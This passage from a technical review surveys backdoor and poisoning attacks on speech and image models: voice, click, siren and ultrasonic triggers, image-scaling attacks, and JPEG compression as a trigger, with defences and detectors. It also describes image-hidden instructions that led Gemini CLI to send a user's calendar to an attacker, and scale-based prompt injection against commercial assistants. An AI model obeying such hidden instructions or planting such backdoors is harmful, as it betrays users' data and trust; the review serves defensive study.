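I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the topic of a news report, the surplus is close to zero, because the words are enough. If Y is whether the speaker is the target, nearly all the information is surplus. Suppose half the clips are the target's, so that there is 1 bit to learn. A probe that is right 98% of the time shows that the audio supplies at least 0.86 bits. If everyone reads the same sentence and the recognizer makes no mistakes, the transcript supplies none.

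Language models that take audio directly receive information that a transcript leaves out, but Billa found that they often behave as if they had only a transcript. He compared several with cascades, in which Whisper transcribed the audio and the same underlying language model processed the text. When sorting news reports into four topics, Ultravox nearly always chose the same topic as its cascade, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. When classifying emotions in dialogue from a television comedy, all three open models did worse than a cascade that had only the words.

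The two models that Billa probed still carried information about the sound. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe for speech energy had an R² of 0.92 at the language model's first layer and 0.86 at its last. For pitch, R² fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Qwen2-Audio is one of the models on which a volume trigger failed, but the energy results make it unlikely that the trigger failed because loudness was lost before the language model.

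Billa also removed the directions that encode pitch and energy. Ultravox's accuracy on emotions fell by only 3 points and Qwen2-Audio's by 18. He concludes that the information is largely unused. But the emotion results are fragile, because removing a larger set of random directions lowered both models' accuracy by more than 20 points. Even if a model ignores voices in normal use, backdoor training can teach it to use them, as the results on Qwen2.5-Omni show.

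### Poisoned encoders in other people's products

Developers of audio language models often start with an encoder that someone else trained. If the encoder contains a backdoor, training the rest of the model on clean data may or may not remove it. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues tested this for transcription and emotion recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025), another version of their typewriter-click study.

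Training only the encoder on poisoned data was enough to create the backdoor. The click then produced the attacker's sentence 95.9% of the time and the label "angry" every time. Training only the connector between the encoder and the language model gave rates of 59.0% for the sentence and 95.9% for the label.

They then froze the encoder from a fully poisoned model and trained the other parts on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared, while the emotion backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time. Some of the emotion figures differ between versions of the paper, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers.

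A likely reason is that later parts trained on clean data can learn to recognize anger but never learn to write the attacker's sentence. A poisoned encoder can make any recording with a click resemble angry speech, and any later part that recognizes anger will then report it. If this is right, someone who poisons a shared encoder with a voice trigger could more easily get one person's speech labeled angry in every product built on that encoder than get it transcribed as a sentence the attacker chose.

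In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) attacked such shared encoders without knowing what developers would use them for. They trained HuBERT and WavLM, two encoders that learn from unlabelled speech, to produce nearly the same vectors for any recording that contains a siren. In effect, the encoders learn to be invariant to everything the person says when a siren is present. With a poisoned HuBERT, the siren raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 98.4% and cut speaker-identification accuracy from 76.9% to 0.7%. With a clean HuBERT, it raised the word error rate only to 14.4%.

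The attack also worked when a loudspeaker played the siren one metre from the microphone, with an error rate above 80%. A trigger can also consist of two sounds in a fixed order. A beep followed by a bark gave an error rate of 81.9%, but the reverse order gave 12.5%, so testing the sounds singly or in the wrong order would have missed the backdoor.

### Sampling rates and ultrasonic triggers

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of an inaudible trigger, a 21,000-hertz tone just above the range of human hearing. They added it to recordings of single spoken words and trained three small networks to recognize the words. Poisoning less than 1% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed nearly 100% of the time.

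Koffas and colleagues converted their recordings from 16,000 to 44,100 samples per second before adding the tone, because the lower rate could not represent it. The conversion probably made the trigger easier to learn, because the converted speech contained nothing above 8,000 hertz that could mask the tone. In a test with a phone, the tone worked from up to a metre away, but only when nobody was speaking. They acknowledge that a lower sampling rate or a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, would defeat the attack.

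A lower sampling rate defeats it only if the software filters the recording first. Suppose a program converts a recording from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second simply by keeping every third sample. A 21,000-hertz tone goes through 21,000 / 16,000 = 1.3125 cycles between one kept sample and the next. A whole cycle brings the wave back to where it was, so the samples are the same as for a tone that completes 0.3125 cycles, which is one at 5,000 hertz. For the nth sample,

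cos(2π · 21,000n / 16,000) = cos(2πn + 2π · 5,000n / 16,000) = cos(2π · 5,000n / 16,000).

This folding, called aliasing, turns an inaudible tone into one in the middle of the range that speech models use. At 8,000 samples per second, the same tone would land at 3,000 hertz. A model trained on data containing the 5,000-hertz tone could learn it as a trigger, and the attacker could then activate the backdoor with a sound that nobody hears. If the developer later switched to a proper resampler, the ultrasonic tone would no longer activate the backdoor, but an audible tone at 5,000 hertz still would.

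Proper resampling removes the high frequencies before it discards any samples. *SpectralBridge* (2026) describes this for AF-Next, an audio language model. The software starts with 32,000 samples per second, filters out most of what lies above 8,000 hertz, and then keeps every second sample. Two recordings that differ only in a 21,000-hertz tone are therefore practically identical after resampling.

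Real filters do not cut off sharply. According to *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021), they start weakening frequencies below the theoretical limit and should also strongly weaken the band from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz. An earlier attack confined its changes to that band because people are less sensitive to those frequencies. The paper suggests that defenders look for unusual energy there or filter the band out themselves.

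The protection also depends on developers keeping the sampling rate low. *SpectralBridge* proposes a way to give audio language models access to higher frequencies, which have good uses. Audio at 32,000 samples per second still can't contain a tone at 21,000 hertz, but it can contain one at 15,000 hertz, which many older people can't hear.

Resampling cannot remove an ultrasonic trigger that the microphone has already converted to audible frequencies. Bartolini and colleagues describe a later attack that relies on microphones distorting ultrasound in this way. The attacker poisons the training data with the audible sounds that a microphone would record, then plays the ultrasonic version near the victim's device. The recording contains the trigger at frequencies that speech models need, so filtering out those frequencies would also damage the speech.

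### A voice over the telephone

Part of what makes a voice recognizable lies outside the range that telephones transmit, although a voice has no single frequency that a filter could remove. The Imperial team limited the main target's recordings to 300–3,400 hertz, as on a traditional phone line. The success rate on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49.0 points over three training runs.

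The average obscures how much the three models differed. Three rates between 0 and 100% can have that mean and standard deviation only if one is at most about 2%, one is around 60% and one is above 96%. The telephone filter therefore disabled the backdoor in one model and barely affected it in another, although the team trained both the same way. The models had apparently learned to recognize the same person by different features of her voice. An attacker could test several models and release one whose backdoor works over the phone.

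Background noise and reverberation reduced the success rate less. It averaged 81.4% with moderate noise and 83.5% with moderate reverberation. The standard deviations again imply that one model was weak, at about 50% with noise and 54% with reverberation, and that the other two were above 94% in both conditions.

### Retraining and disguising the voice

Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium. For two of the targets, the backdoor's success rate fell from 55.4% and 66.4% to at most 2.3%, even when the new data contained none of the target's speech. The Imperial team therefore see the main danger in models that people use without further training.

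The backdoor was harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Training it on clean recordings from the European Parliament reduced the attack's success rate from 41.8% to 19.2% for one target speaker, but only from 50.9% to 45.7% for the other. Clean interview recordings worked better, but the second target's backdoor disappeared completely only when they included her own voice. A developer who doesn't know whose voice the attacker chose can't ensure that the recordings include it.

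Retraining also has to be extensive enough to remove the backdoor. When Fortier and colleagues retrained the upper 15 of their poisoned emotion model's 24 encoder layers on clean data, the click still triggered the backdoor 95.4% of the time, although those were the layers that had learned it. Updating all 24 reduced this to 19.1%, close to the 13.8% error rate they report for a clean model. Yun and colleagues found that their usual fine-tuning, on 10 hours of speech, left the backdoor intact. Bringing the error rate on speech with the siren below 20% took at least 80 hours of transcribed speech and about 13 times the usual training time.

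The other defence in *You Are the Trigger* disguises every voice before the model receives it. One method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps its rhythm and intonation. It reduced the backdoor's success rate on Whisper-medium to 7.3% for one target and 3.4% for another. A second method recognizes the words and generates a new recording in a different voice, which nearly eliminated the backdoor. Either method would be a poor choice for a product that has to identify speakers.

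The team then added disguised recordings of the target to the poisoned training data. Success rose to between 74.0% and 99.1% with the first method and between 52.6% and 90.5% with the second. The second result is surprising because, if the new recording depended only on the words, it would contain no trace of the original voice for a model to learn. Some of the target's rhythm or pitch may leak through, or the models may have learned to react to the sound of the disguise itself. In that case, they would also misbehave on anyone else's disguised speech. The reported success rates cover only the target's speech, so they do not distinguish between these explanations.

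## Image resizing that hides or reveals content

Careless image scaling can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, much as careless resampling can turn an inaudible tone into one that a speech model responds to. Many programs shrink an image using only some of its pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels the program uses can change only those, and a person looking at the full-size image may notice nothing. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

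Averaging all the pixels prevents the original attack, which hides content in scattered pixels, but not a 2026 version that hides text in coarse patterns of light and dark.

### Which pixels count

When software shrinks an image by a factor of 8 per side, each pixel of the small image corresponds to a block of 64 pixels in the large one. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 63. Plain bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of at most four pixels around a sampling point, and plain bicubic scaling uses at most 16. Area scaling averages all 64 pixels in the block.

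Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a general bound. If the image shrinks by a factor β per side, and the window over which the software averages is σ pixels wide, then the share r of pixels that the software uses is

r ≤ σ² / β².

For each output pixel, nearest-neighbour scaling reads a window 1 pixel wide, bilinear 2 and bicubic 4. Shrinking an image by a factor of 8 in each dimension therefore uses 1/64, 4/64 and 16/64 of the original's pixels, respectively. Doubling the original's width and height while keeping the output size fixed cuts each share to a quarter. Attackers usually choose the size of the image they send, so they can make their changes sparser by sending a larger one.

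The software may use fewer pixels than the bound allows. Bilinear scaling gives a pixel less weight the further it lies from the sampling point, and none at a distance of one pixel. If the sampling point falls exactly on a pixel, that pixel alone determines the result. Quiring and colleagues found that this happened at every whole-number factor in the version of TensorFlow they examined, and at odd factors in the OpenCV library. At a factor of 8, TensorFlow's bilinear scaling therefore used 1 pixel in 64, the same as nearest-neighbour scaling.

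### A grid worked by hand

Take a plain light-grey image of 8 by 8 pixels, each with brightness 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The software shrinks it by a factor of 4 to 2 by 2 pixels. An attacker wants the small image to be a checkerboard and knows that the software copies the top-left pixel of each 4-by-4 block. Blackening two pixels is enough:

```
  0 200 200 200 200 200 200 200
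200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200
200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200
200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200
200 200 200 200   0 200 200 200
200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200
200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200
200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200
```

The result depends on the scaling method:

| Method | Pixels used per block | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, top-left pixel | 1 of 16 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
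| Bilinear, sampling the block's centre | 4 of 16 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Area | 16 of 16 | 187.5 | 200 | 200 | 187.5 |

Nearest-neighbour scaling produces the attacker's checkerboard. Bilinear scaling uses only the four middle pixels of each block, so it misses the black ones. To get the checkerboard from bilinear scaling, the attacker would have to blacken those four pixels in two blocks. Area scaling averages all 16 pixels, so a black pixel leaves only a faint trace, and its block comes out at (15 × 200 + 0) / 16 = 187.5 instead of 200. To get a black pixel from area scaling, the attacker would have to blacken the whole block, and then anyone could see the checkerboard at full size.

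With nearest-neighbour scaling, the model is invariant to 60 of the 64 pixels and depends only on the other four. Two images that look quite different to a person can therefore become the same input, and two that look alike can become different inputs. A reviewer who checks images at full size sees mostly pixels that the model never receives.

This works with real photographs too. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) hid 1,000 photographs in 1,000 others, which he had first scaled to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. After the Inception classifier's software shrank the images to 299 by 299, the classifier correctly named the hidden picture's subject 86.6% of the time, close to its 86.9% accuracy on untouched photographs. It named the visible picture's subject 0.2% of the time.

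The attack depends on the exact output size. VGG16, a classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, never ranked the hidden subject first. But its accuracy on the visible subject fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because the scaling sampled some of the altered pixels. An attacker can also target several sizes with one image. One of Lohn's images shows a sloth at full size, a shark at Inception's size and a boat at VGG16's.

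Keeping the scaling method and output size secret gives limited protection. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) describes an algorithm that caused misclassifications in image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, although these companies did not disclose them.

### Hiding triggers from people who check the data

A person checking training images for backdoors might look for a recurring mark, such as a black square in one corner. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used scaling to hide such a square. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny photographs in ten classes, from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels. They then altered some of them so that a black square appeared in the lower-left corner only after TensorFlow shrank them again, and relabelled these images as the attacker's chosen class.

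With 5% of the training images altered, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and hiding the square did not lower its success rate. Hiding it in the test images instead worked equally well. The large images have some odd noise in the corner that is visible up close, but a hurried reviewer would probably miss it.

The set-up favoured the attacker because the scaling factor was exactly 8, at which TensorFlow's bilinear scaling uses only 1 pixel in 64. But hiding the square doesn't hide the wrong label, so a reviewer could still notice a frog labelled as a truck. Quiring and Rieck therefore tried a second attack that keeps the labels correct. It blends a faint copy of one particular dog into many pictures of cats, so that the model later classifies that dog as a cat. Scaling hid the faint dog from reviewers and lowered the attack's success rate only slightly.

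*TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack on object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. The trigger is an ordinary blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. The attacker photographs a scene with someone wearing the T-shirt, edits that person out of an enlarged copy, and hides the original photograph in the copy. Reviewers who check the large image see a correct box around every person and object. When the training software shrinks the image, the person in the T-shirt reappears without a box, so the detector learns to treat people in that T-shirt as background.

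Altering 20 of 14,041 images was enough to make a detector called YOLOv4 miss the wearer most of the time. With three carefully chosen sets of 20, the miss rate was 90% to 94%, averaged over 16 test videos. Randomly chosen sets were less reliable, and one reached only 59%. Once the detector is in use, the wearer doesn't need to manipulate any images.

### Finding altered images

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports detecting scaling attacks with 99.9% accuracy, but it tested attacks that replace the whole picture. A small trigger is harder to find because it leaves most of the image unchanged.

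*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compared 19 detection methods on both kinds of attack. The best method made no mistakes on whole-picture changes. When the change was a black square covering 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the small image, the best method was 89.8% accurate, and 15 of the 19, including all of Kim and colleagues' methods, did about as well as guessing.

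The best detection methods look for peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The altered pixels lie on a grid, so they produce peaks at predictable places. An attacker who knows this can weaken the peaks, which reduced the leading method's accuracy on small triggers from 87.1% to 33.1%, while the backdoor still worked about 77.5% of the time. Methods that compare pixels directly held up better against attackers who replace the whole picture. For small triggers, these methods have to compare the image patch by patch, and an attacker might evade them by spreading a trigger over several patches.

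### Hidden instructions in deployed assistants

Early image-scaling attacks targeted classifiers that needed inputs of a fixed size. Attackers can also target assistants that accept both images and text by hiding a written instruction in the image, without tampering with the model's training.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security firm Trail of Bits (2025), demonstrated this attack on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. In the most serious case, a user gave an innocent-looking image to Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. Downscaling revealed instructions in the image, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. It did not ask for confirmation because the tool connection's default configuration approved every action automatically.

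The firm first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to work out how each product scaled images. To exploit bicubic scaling, it then brightened selected pixels in a dark part of a picture. Downscaling turned that area red but left the pixels forming the letters black, so the text became readable. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large image to the user, so even a careful user would have checked that version instead of the downscaled one.

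There is less evidence on how often such attacks succeed. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates of 87% and 91% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it used only 20 images, and its abstract gives the rate as 84.5%.

### What averaging removes

Area scaling removes the attacker's main advantage because it weights every pixel in a block equally. Anti-aliasing, which widens the averaging window as the image shrinks more, has much the same effect. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring and colleagues attacked area scaling and could still produce any small image they wanted, but they usually had to change about half the pixels, and the hidden picture was always visible at full size.

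They also showed altered images to 36 people. Participants usually missed the hidden picture when the images had been made for OpenCV or TensorFlow and the scaling factor was above 5. They always spotted it when the images had been made for bilinear or bicubic scaling in Pillow, which widens its window automatically.

Averaging pixels through anti-aliasing slightly reduces accuracy and can be far slower on large images. In Lohn's test, it lowered Inception's accuracy on untouched photographs from 86.9% to 85.0%. With anti-aliasing, Inception classified altered photographs as the visible subject 82.1% of the time and as the hidden one 0.3% of the time. The altered pixels still add a little noise, which sometimes causes mistakes.

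Quiring and colleagues offer a filter that repairs the image before scaling. It replaces each pixel that the scaling will use with the median of nearby pixels that the scaling won't use. This restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of altered images.

In 2020, according to Lohn, TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default, while scikit-image had anti-aliasing switched on. PyTorch's image tools were less vulnerable because they used Pillow. Defaults change between versions, so developers should test the software they run. They can take a black image, turn one pixel white, shrink the image, and repeat for every pixel. If most of the white pixels disappear from the smaller image, the software is vulnerable. Trail of Bits found that some widely used products were still vulnerable in 2025.

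### Text that averaging reveals

Area scaling averages neighboring pixels, so it preserves a message hidden in those averages and can make it easier to see. Suppose the pixels in one block alternate between 40 and 200, and those in the next between 0 and 160. At full size, both blocks look like busy texture. Area scaling turns them into flat patches of 120 and 80, and the edge between them becomes clear. An attacker can build letters out of such blocks.

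In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to hide instructions in textures such as foliage, woven fabric and reptile scales. They counted an image as a success if a model reported the text at 64 by 64 pixels but not at 512 by 512. An average of 58.75% of the images succeeded across four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate test on a smaller open model, switching to area scaling lowered the success rate only from 68% to 67%.

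The rate fell to 17.7% when the software shrank the same images to 128 pixels per side, and to 6.9% at 224. Zhao and colleagues had designed the images to be shrunk by a factor of 8, so these lower rates are only limited reassurance for products that keep images large. OpenAI's "low" setting shrinks a 4,096-pixel image by the same factor, to 512 pixels, but they did not test images that large. For the full-size images, they measured only whether models reported the text, so people may be able to see it.

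Recovering the text rarely led a model to act on it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash detected hidden instructions 67.7% of the time, up from 37.3% in the baseline, but took a harmful action only 4.0% of the time, up from 2.3%.

Comparing several sizes works better than changing the scaling method. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read the text in an image at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. Against an attacker who had trained the generator to evade it, the rate still fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. The drawback is that the model must read every image ten times.

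### Showing reviewers the small image

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If software shrinks them, the firm advises showing users the image that the model receives, even in command-line tools. Showing this image also helps against text hidden in texture, since a person can read the text in the small image too.

The preview has to be the pipeline's actual output. A web page that shrinks the original to fit the screen may use a different scaling method and produce an image that matches neither the original nor the model's input.

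A correct preview helps only if someone notices the problem. In the T-shirt attack, a reviewer of the small images would have to spot 20 people without boxes among 14,041 images. When an assistant collects images from web pages by itself, there may be no reviewer. Trail of Bits therefore considers it more important to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

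### Whether resizing destroys small triggers

Resizing can also remove an attacker's trigger if the trigger is small enough. For example, an image might contain a black 3-by-3-pixel square on a light background, and software might shrink the image by a factor of 8. Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps only every eighth pixel in each direction. A randomly placed square covers one of these pixels with probability (3/8)², or about 14%, and then appears as one black pixel in the small image. Otherwise it vanishes, and the model's output cannot depend on it.

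Area scaling instead averages all the pixels in each block. If the square lies within one block, the average is 55 × 200 / 64, or about 172, so the trigger survives as a pixel 28 levels darker than its neighbours. A much fainter mark can disappear. Darkening a single pixel by 20 levels lowers the average by only 0.3, and this difference is lost when the result is rounded to a whole brightness level.

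Resizing does little to stop an attacker who knows the pipeline. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker can place the trigger square on pixels that the software will keep. With area scaling, the trigger fades in the poisoned training images just as it does in later ones, so the model can learn the faded version. Resizing is more likely to help when it changes after training, for example when a developer moves a backdoored model to a lower image resolution. Depending on the model, the backdoor may still respond to the fainter trigger, so the developer would have to test it. A large trigger, such as a T-shirt, survives any resizing that leaves the picture recognizable.

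## Camera and compression traces in image encoders

Cameras and the software that saves image files leave traces in the pixels, so a model receives these traces even without the image's metadata. People rarely notice them, but many image encoders represent them clearly enough for a linear probe to identify the compression setting, or to predict the camera's manufacturer much better than chance.

Image encoders probably keep these traces because some subjects in the training data correlate with particular cameras and settings, so the traces help with prediction. Researchers have built backdoors triggered by compression and by photos from a particular phone, but in small image classifiers, not in the large encoders that keep the most traces.

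### How a photograph acquires its traces

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by rounding. The software converts the image into one channel for brightness and two for colour, then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size from a table and stores the result rounded to a whole number. To display the image, software multiplies the stored numbers by the same step sizes.

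JPEG compression rounds the strength of each pattern in an image to a multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 40 and a strength of 4 becomes 0. The steps are larger for fine patterns, where people notice errors less, and a lower quality setting makes all the steps larger. A JPEG image therefore lacks some of the original's finest detail, and the strengths that remain are close to multiples of the steps. Many programs also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

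Cameras leave traces in the pictures they take. *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (Guo and Qian, 2023) explains that a phone's sensor sits behind a mosaic of colour filters, so software has to work out each pixel's full colour from its neighbours. Different cameras use different methods for this. Lenses and sensors also have small defects, and each camera adjusts and compresses the picture in its own way.

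### What the encoders retain

Ramos and colleagues grouped their 47 encoders by training method. Supervised encoders learn from labelled examples to name the subject of a picture. Self-supervised encoders learn largely by matching altered views of the same picture. Image-and-caption encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match pictures with text.

To test for traces of processing, the researchers processed each training image with a random setting, froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the setting. Because the settings were random, the probe could not predict them from what the picture showed.

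| Property | Settings | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Half size, original or double size | 33.3% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the most sensitive image-and-caption encoders exceeded 80% on all three properties. The images had first gone through each encoder's usual resizing and cropping, so the traces evidently survive those steps.

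Camera properties are harder to test because nobody can assign them at random after a photograph is taken. If people photograph birds with long lenses, a probe could identify the lens by recognizing a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data, put no photographer in both the training and test sets, and covered the middle 95% of each picture. A centred square of that size leaves a border about three pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, and the encoders could no longer recognize subjects from it.

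Even so, a probe on every image-and-caption encoder identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. No probe on a self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. Probes did better on uncovered pictures, which suggests that the subject reveals something about the camera.

### When traces affect what an encoder treats as similar

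To check whether the traces had any effect, Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet test image from the ten training images with the most similar vectors. They then made the processing favor wrong answers by giving training images of the correct class a different setting from the test image and all other training images the same setting as the test image.

Suppose an encoder gives a photograph of a cat a similarity of 0.70 to photographs of other cats and 0.66 to photographs of foxes, and sharing a compression setting adds 0.05. If only the fox photographs share the cat's setting, their similarity rises to 0.71 and they become its nearest matches. If only the other cat photographs share it, their similarity rises to 0.75, and their lead over the foxes grows from 0.04 to 0.09.

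JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Image-and-caption encoders were affected most and self-supervised ones least. But both arrangements are artificial. When the training images had random settings, as in an ordinary mixed collection, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal, so the traces matter mainly when they correlate with the subject of the image.

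The camera test used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other things. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. An encoder that found almost every partner in the easier condition could fall below 85% in the harder one. Nearly all the smartphone pictures came from models released since 2018, and the digital cameras dated from 2014 or earlier, so people may have been able to see some of the differences between the two sets of pictures.

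### Why encoders learn the traces

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They examined about 40 million captioned web images from the public LAION collection that still had their camera data. Pictures about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds differed from pictures of kitchens in exposure time. If signs of a long lens make "football" more probable, training rewards an encoder for detecting them, and they are simpler to learn than what football looks like.

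Cramér's V measures how closely two properties are associated, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are as closely tied as possible. V between JPEG settings and subject was 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to traces.

This comparison is weak evidence because the two versions also differ in size and content. With so many classes, chance alone would produce a V of roughly 0.03 for the smaller version and 0.04 for the larger, unless the calculation corrects for it, so part of the difference in V may be due to chance.

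Stojnić and colleagues provide much better evidence from a controlled experiment. They combined eleven quality levels with two colour resolutions to define 22 JPEG settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, so V is roughly p. When p is 1, knowing the setting narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to about 45.

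The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on each version. At p = 0, a probe identified JPEG settings only slightly better than chance, and less well than in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. Its accuracy rose as p increased, as did accuracy at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the experiment had not linked any of these to the classes. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

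The networks also used the compression to classify images. As the association between classes and JPEG settings grew strong, the networks became worse at classifying ordinary test images but better at classifying test images that followed the same compression rule. Linking classes to image sizes instead produced similar results.

For camera properties, the researchers had to select images instead of altering them. They drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION. The association between a caption's topic and the combination of camera manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity was 0.396 in the first set, 0.255 in the second, which was a random sample, and 0.166 in the third. They trained encoders on each set in the same way as CLIP. Traces consistently disturbed judgements of subject matter most in the encoders trained on the set with the strongest association, and tended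 to disturb them least in those trained on the set with the weakest.

The probes gave no clear pattern, though. If encoders learn traces because they are useful, a stronger association should make the traces easier to read from the vectors. Stojnić and colleagues treat the disturbance as the more important sign, which is reasonable because the disturbance shows an effect on the encoder's output. But selection also changes which images an encoder sees, so the LAION result is less conclusive than the ImageNet one.

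The association between traces and subjects may not be the whole explanation. The team also trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed with the same high-quality setting. Probes on this network still identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6%, compared with 37.3% and 63.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs. The researchers suspect that the generator has learned to reproduce the traces that go with each subject. Alternatively, learning to classify pictures may make a network somewhat sensitive to fine detail even when the detail has no link to the subject.

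### Reducing the traces

Some augmentations make camera and compression traces less reliable clues. Blur removes fine detail, greyscale conversion removes colour, and colour jitter randomly changes properties such as brightness and contrast. The subject usually stays recognizable, so training with these augmentations tends to make the encoder rely more on the subject.

Augmentation probably explains much of the advantage of self-supervised encoders. When an encoder learns to match two views of one picture, both views come from the same camera and file, so camera and compression traces would help it match them. Altering each view separately makes the traces less helpful. Stojnić and colleagues think these encoders still keep some traces because the traces remain somewhat useful. But augmentation doesn't explain every difference between encoders. Ramos and colleagues point out that SigLIP,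 an image-and-caption encoder from Google, retains less information about JPEG compression than similar encoders, even though it was trained without heavy augmentation.

Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer after already trained encoders and train it against a classifier. They first train the classifier to predict each image's JPEG setting from the layer's output. They then freeze the classifier and train the layer to make the classifier maximally uncertain, push apart the vectors of images that share a setting, and keep each vector close to its original value. They repeat the two stages ten times.

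The table shows how the two methods affected a ResNet-50. The last column gives the difference in classification accuracy, in percentage points, between the setup where JPEG settings favour the right class and the setup where they favour the wrong classes.

| Method | JPEG probe | Resizing probe | Manufacturer probe | Classification accuracy | Effect of JPEG settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 |
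| Jitter, blur and greyscale | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 |

Using both methods nearly eliminated the effect of JPEG settings on classification but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The layer also reduced traces of resizing and of the camera, although it was trained using only JPEG settings. All the probes still performed well above chance, so the network still represented the traces.

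The linear layer may hide information without destroying it. Write x for the encoder's vector and W for the layer's matrix. A linear probe computes a weighted sum a·x, with a as a row of weights. If W has an inverse, the same sum is available from the layer's output, because

a·x = (aW⁻¹)·(Wx).

An ideal linear probe would therefore do equally well before and after the layer. For accuracy to fall, the layer must either discard some directions or shrink them so much that ordinary training has trouble using them. If it only shrinks them, someone could train later parts of the model on poisoned data to amplify the trace again.

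Removing traces can make a classifier more robust. With the three augmentations, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of familiar objects, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The linear layer also helped many existing encoders on unusual images, mostly those that had been sensitive to traces, but it sometimes made less sensitive ones worse.

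Sensitivity to camera and compression traces can help detect AI-generated images, which can differ from photographs in fine detail. Stojnić and colleagues built a simple detector that labels each image as real or generated by copying the label of the most similar known example. With vectors from an ordinary ResNet-50, it averaged 57.3% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It did noticeably better with networks trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to their class. An encoder that ignored all traces would probably work poorly in this kind of detector.

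### Compression as a trigger

An attacker can create an invisible trigger by saving an image as a JPEG. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, compressed some training images this way, relabelled them as the attacker's chosen class and trained small classifiers on the result. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on four standard datasets of handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces. On the small photographs, about 50 poisoned images were enough if the compression was strong.

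The face pictures were already JPEGs, so their trigger was a second round of compression. The attack could also work without false labels. Compressing a tenth of the pictures in one class of a dataset of small photographs at quality 30 made the classifier assign nearly all compressed pictures to that class.

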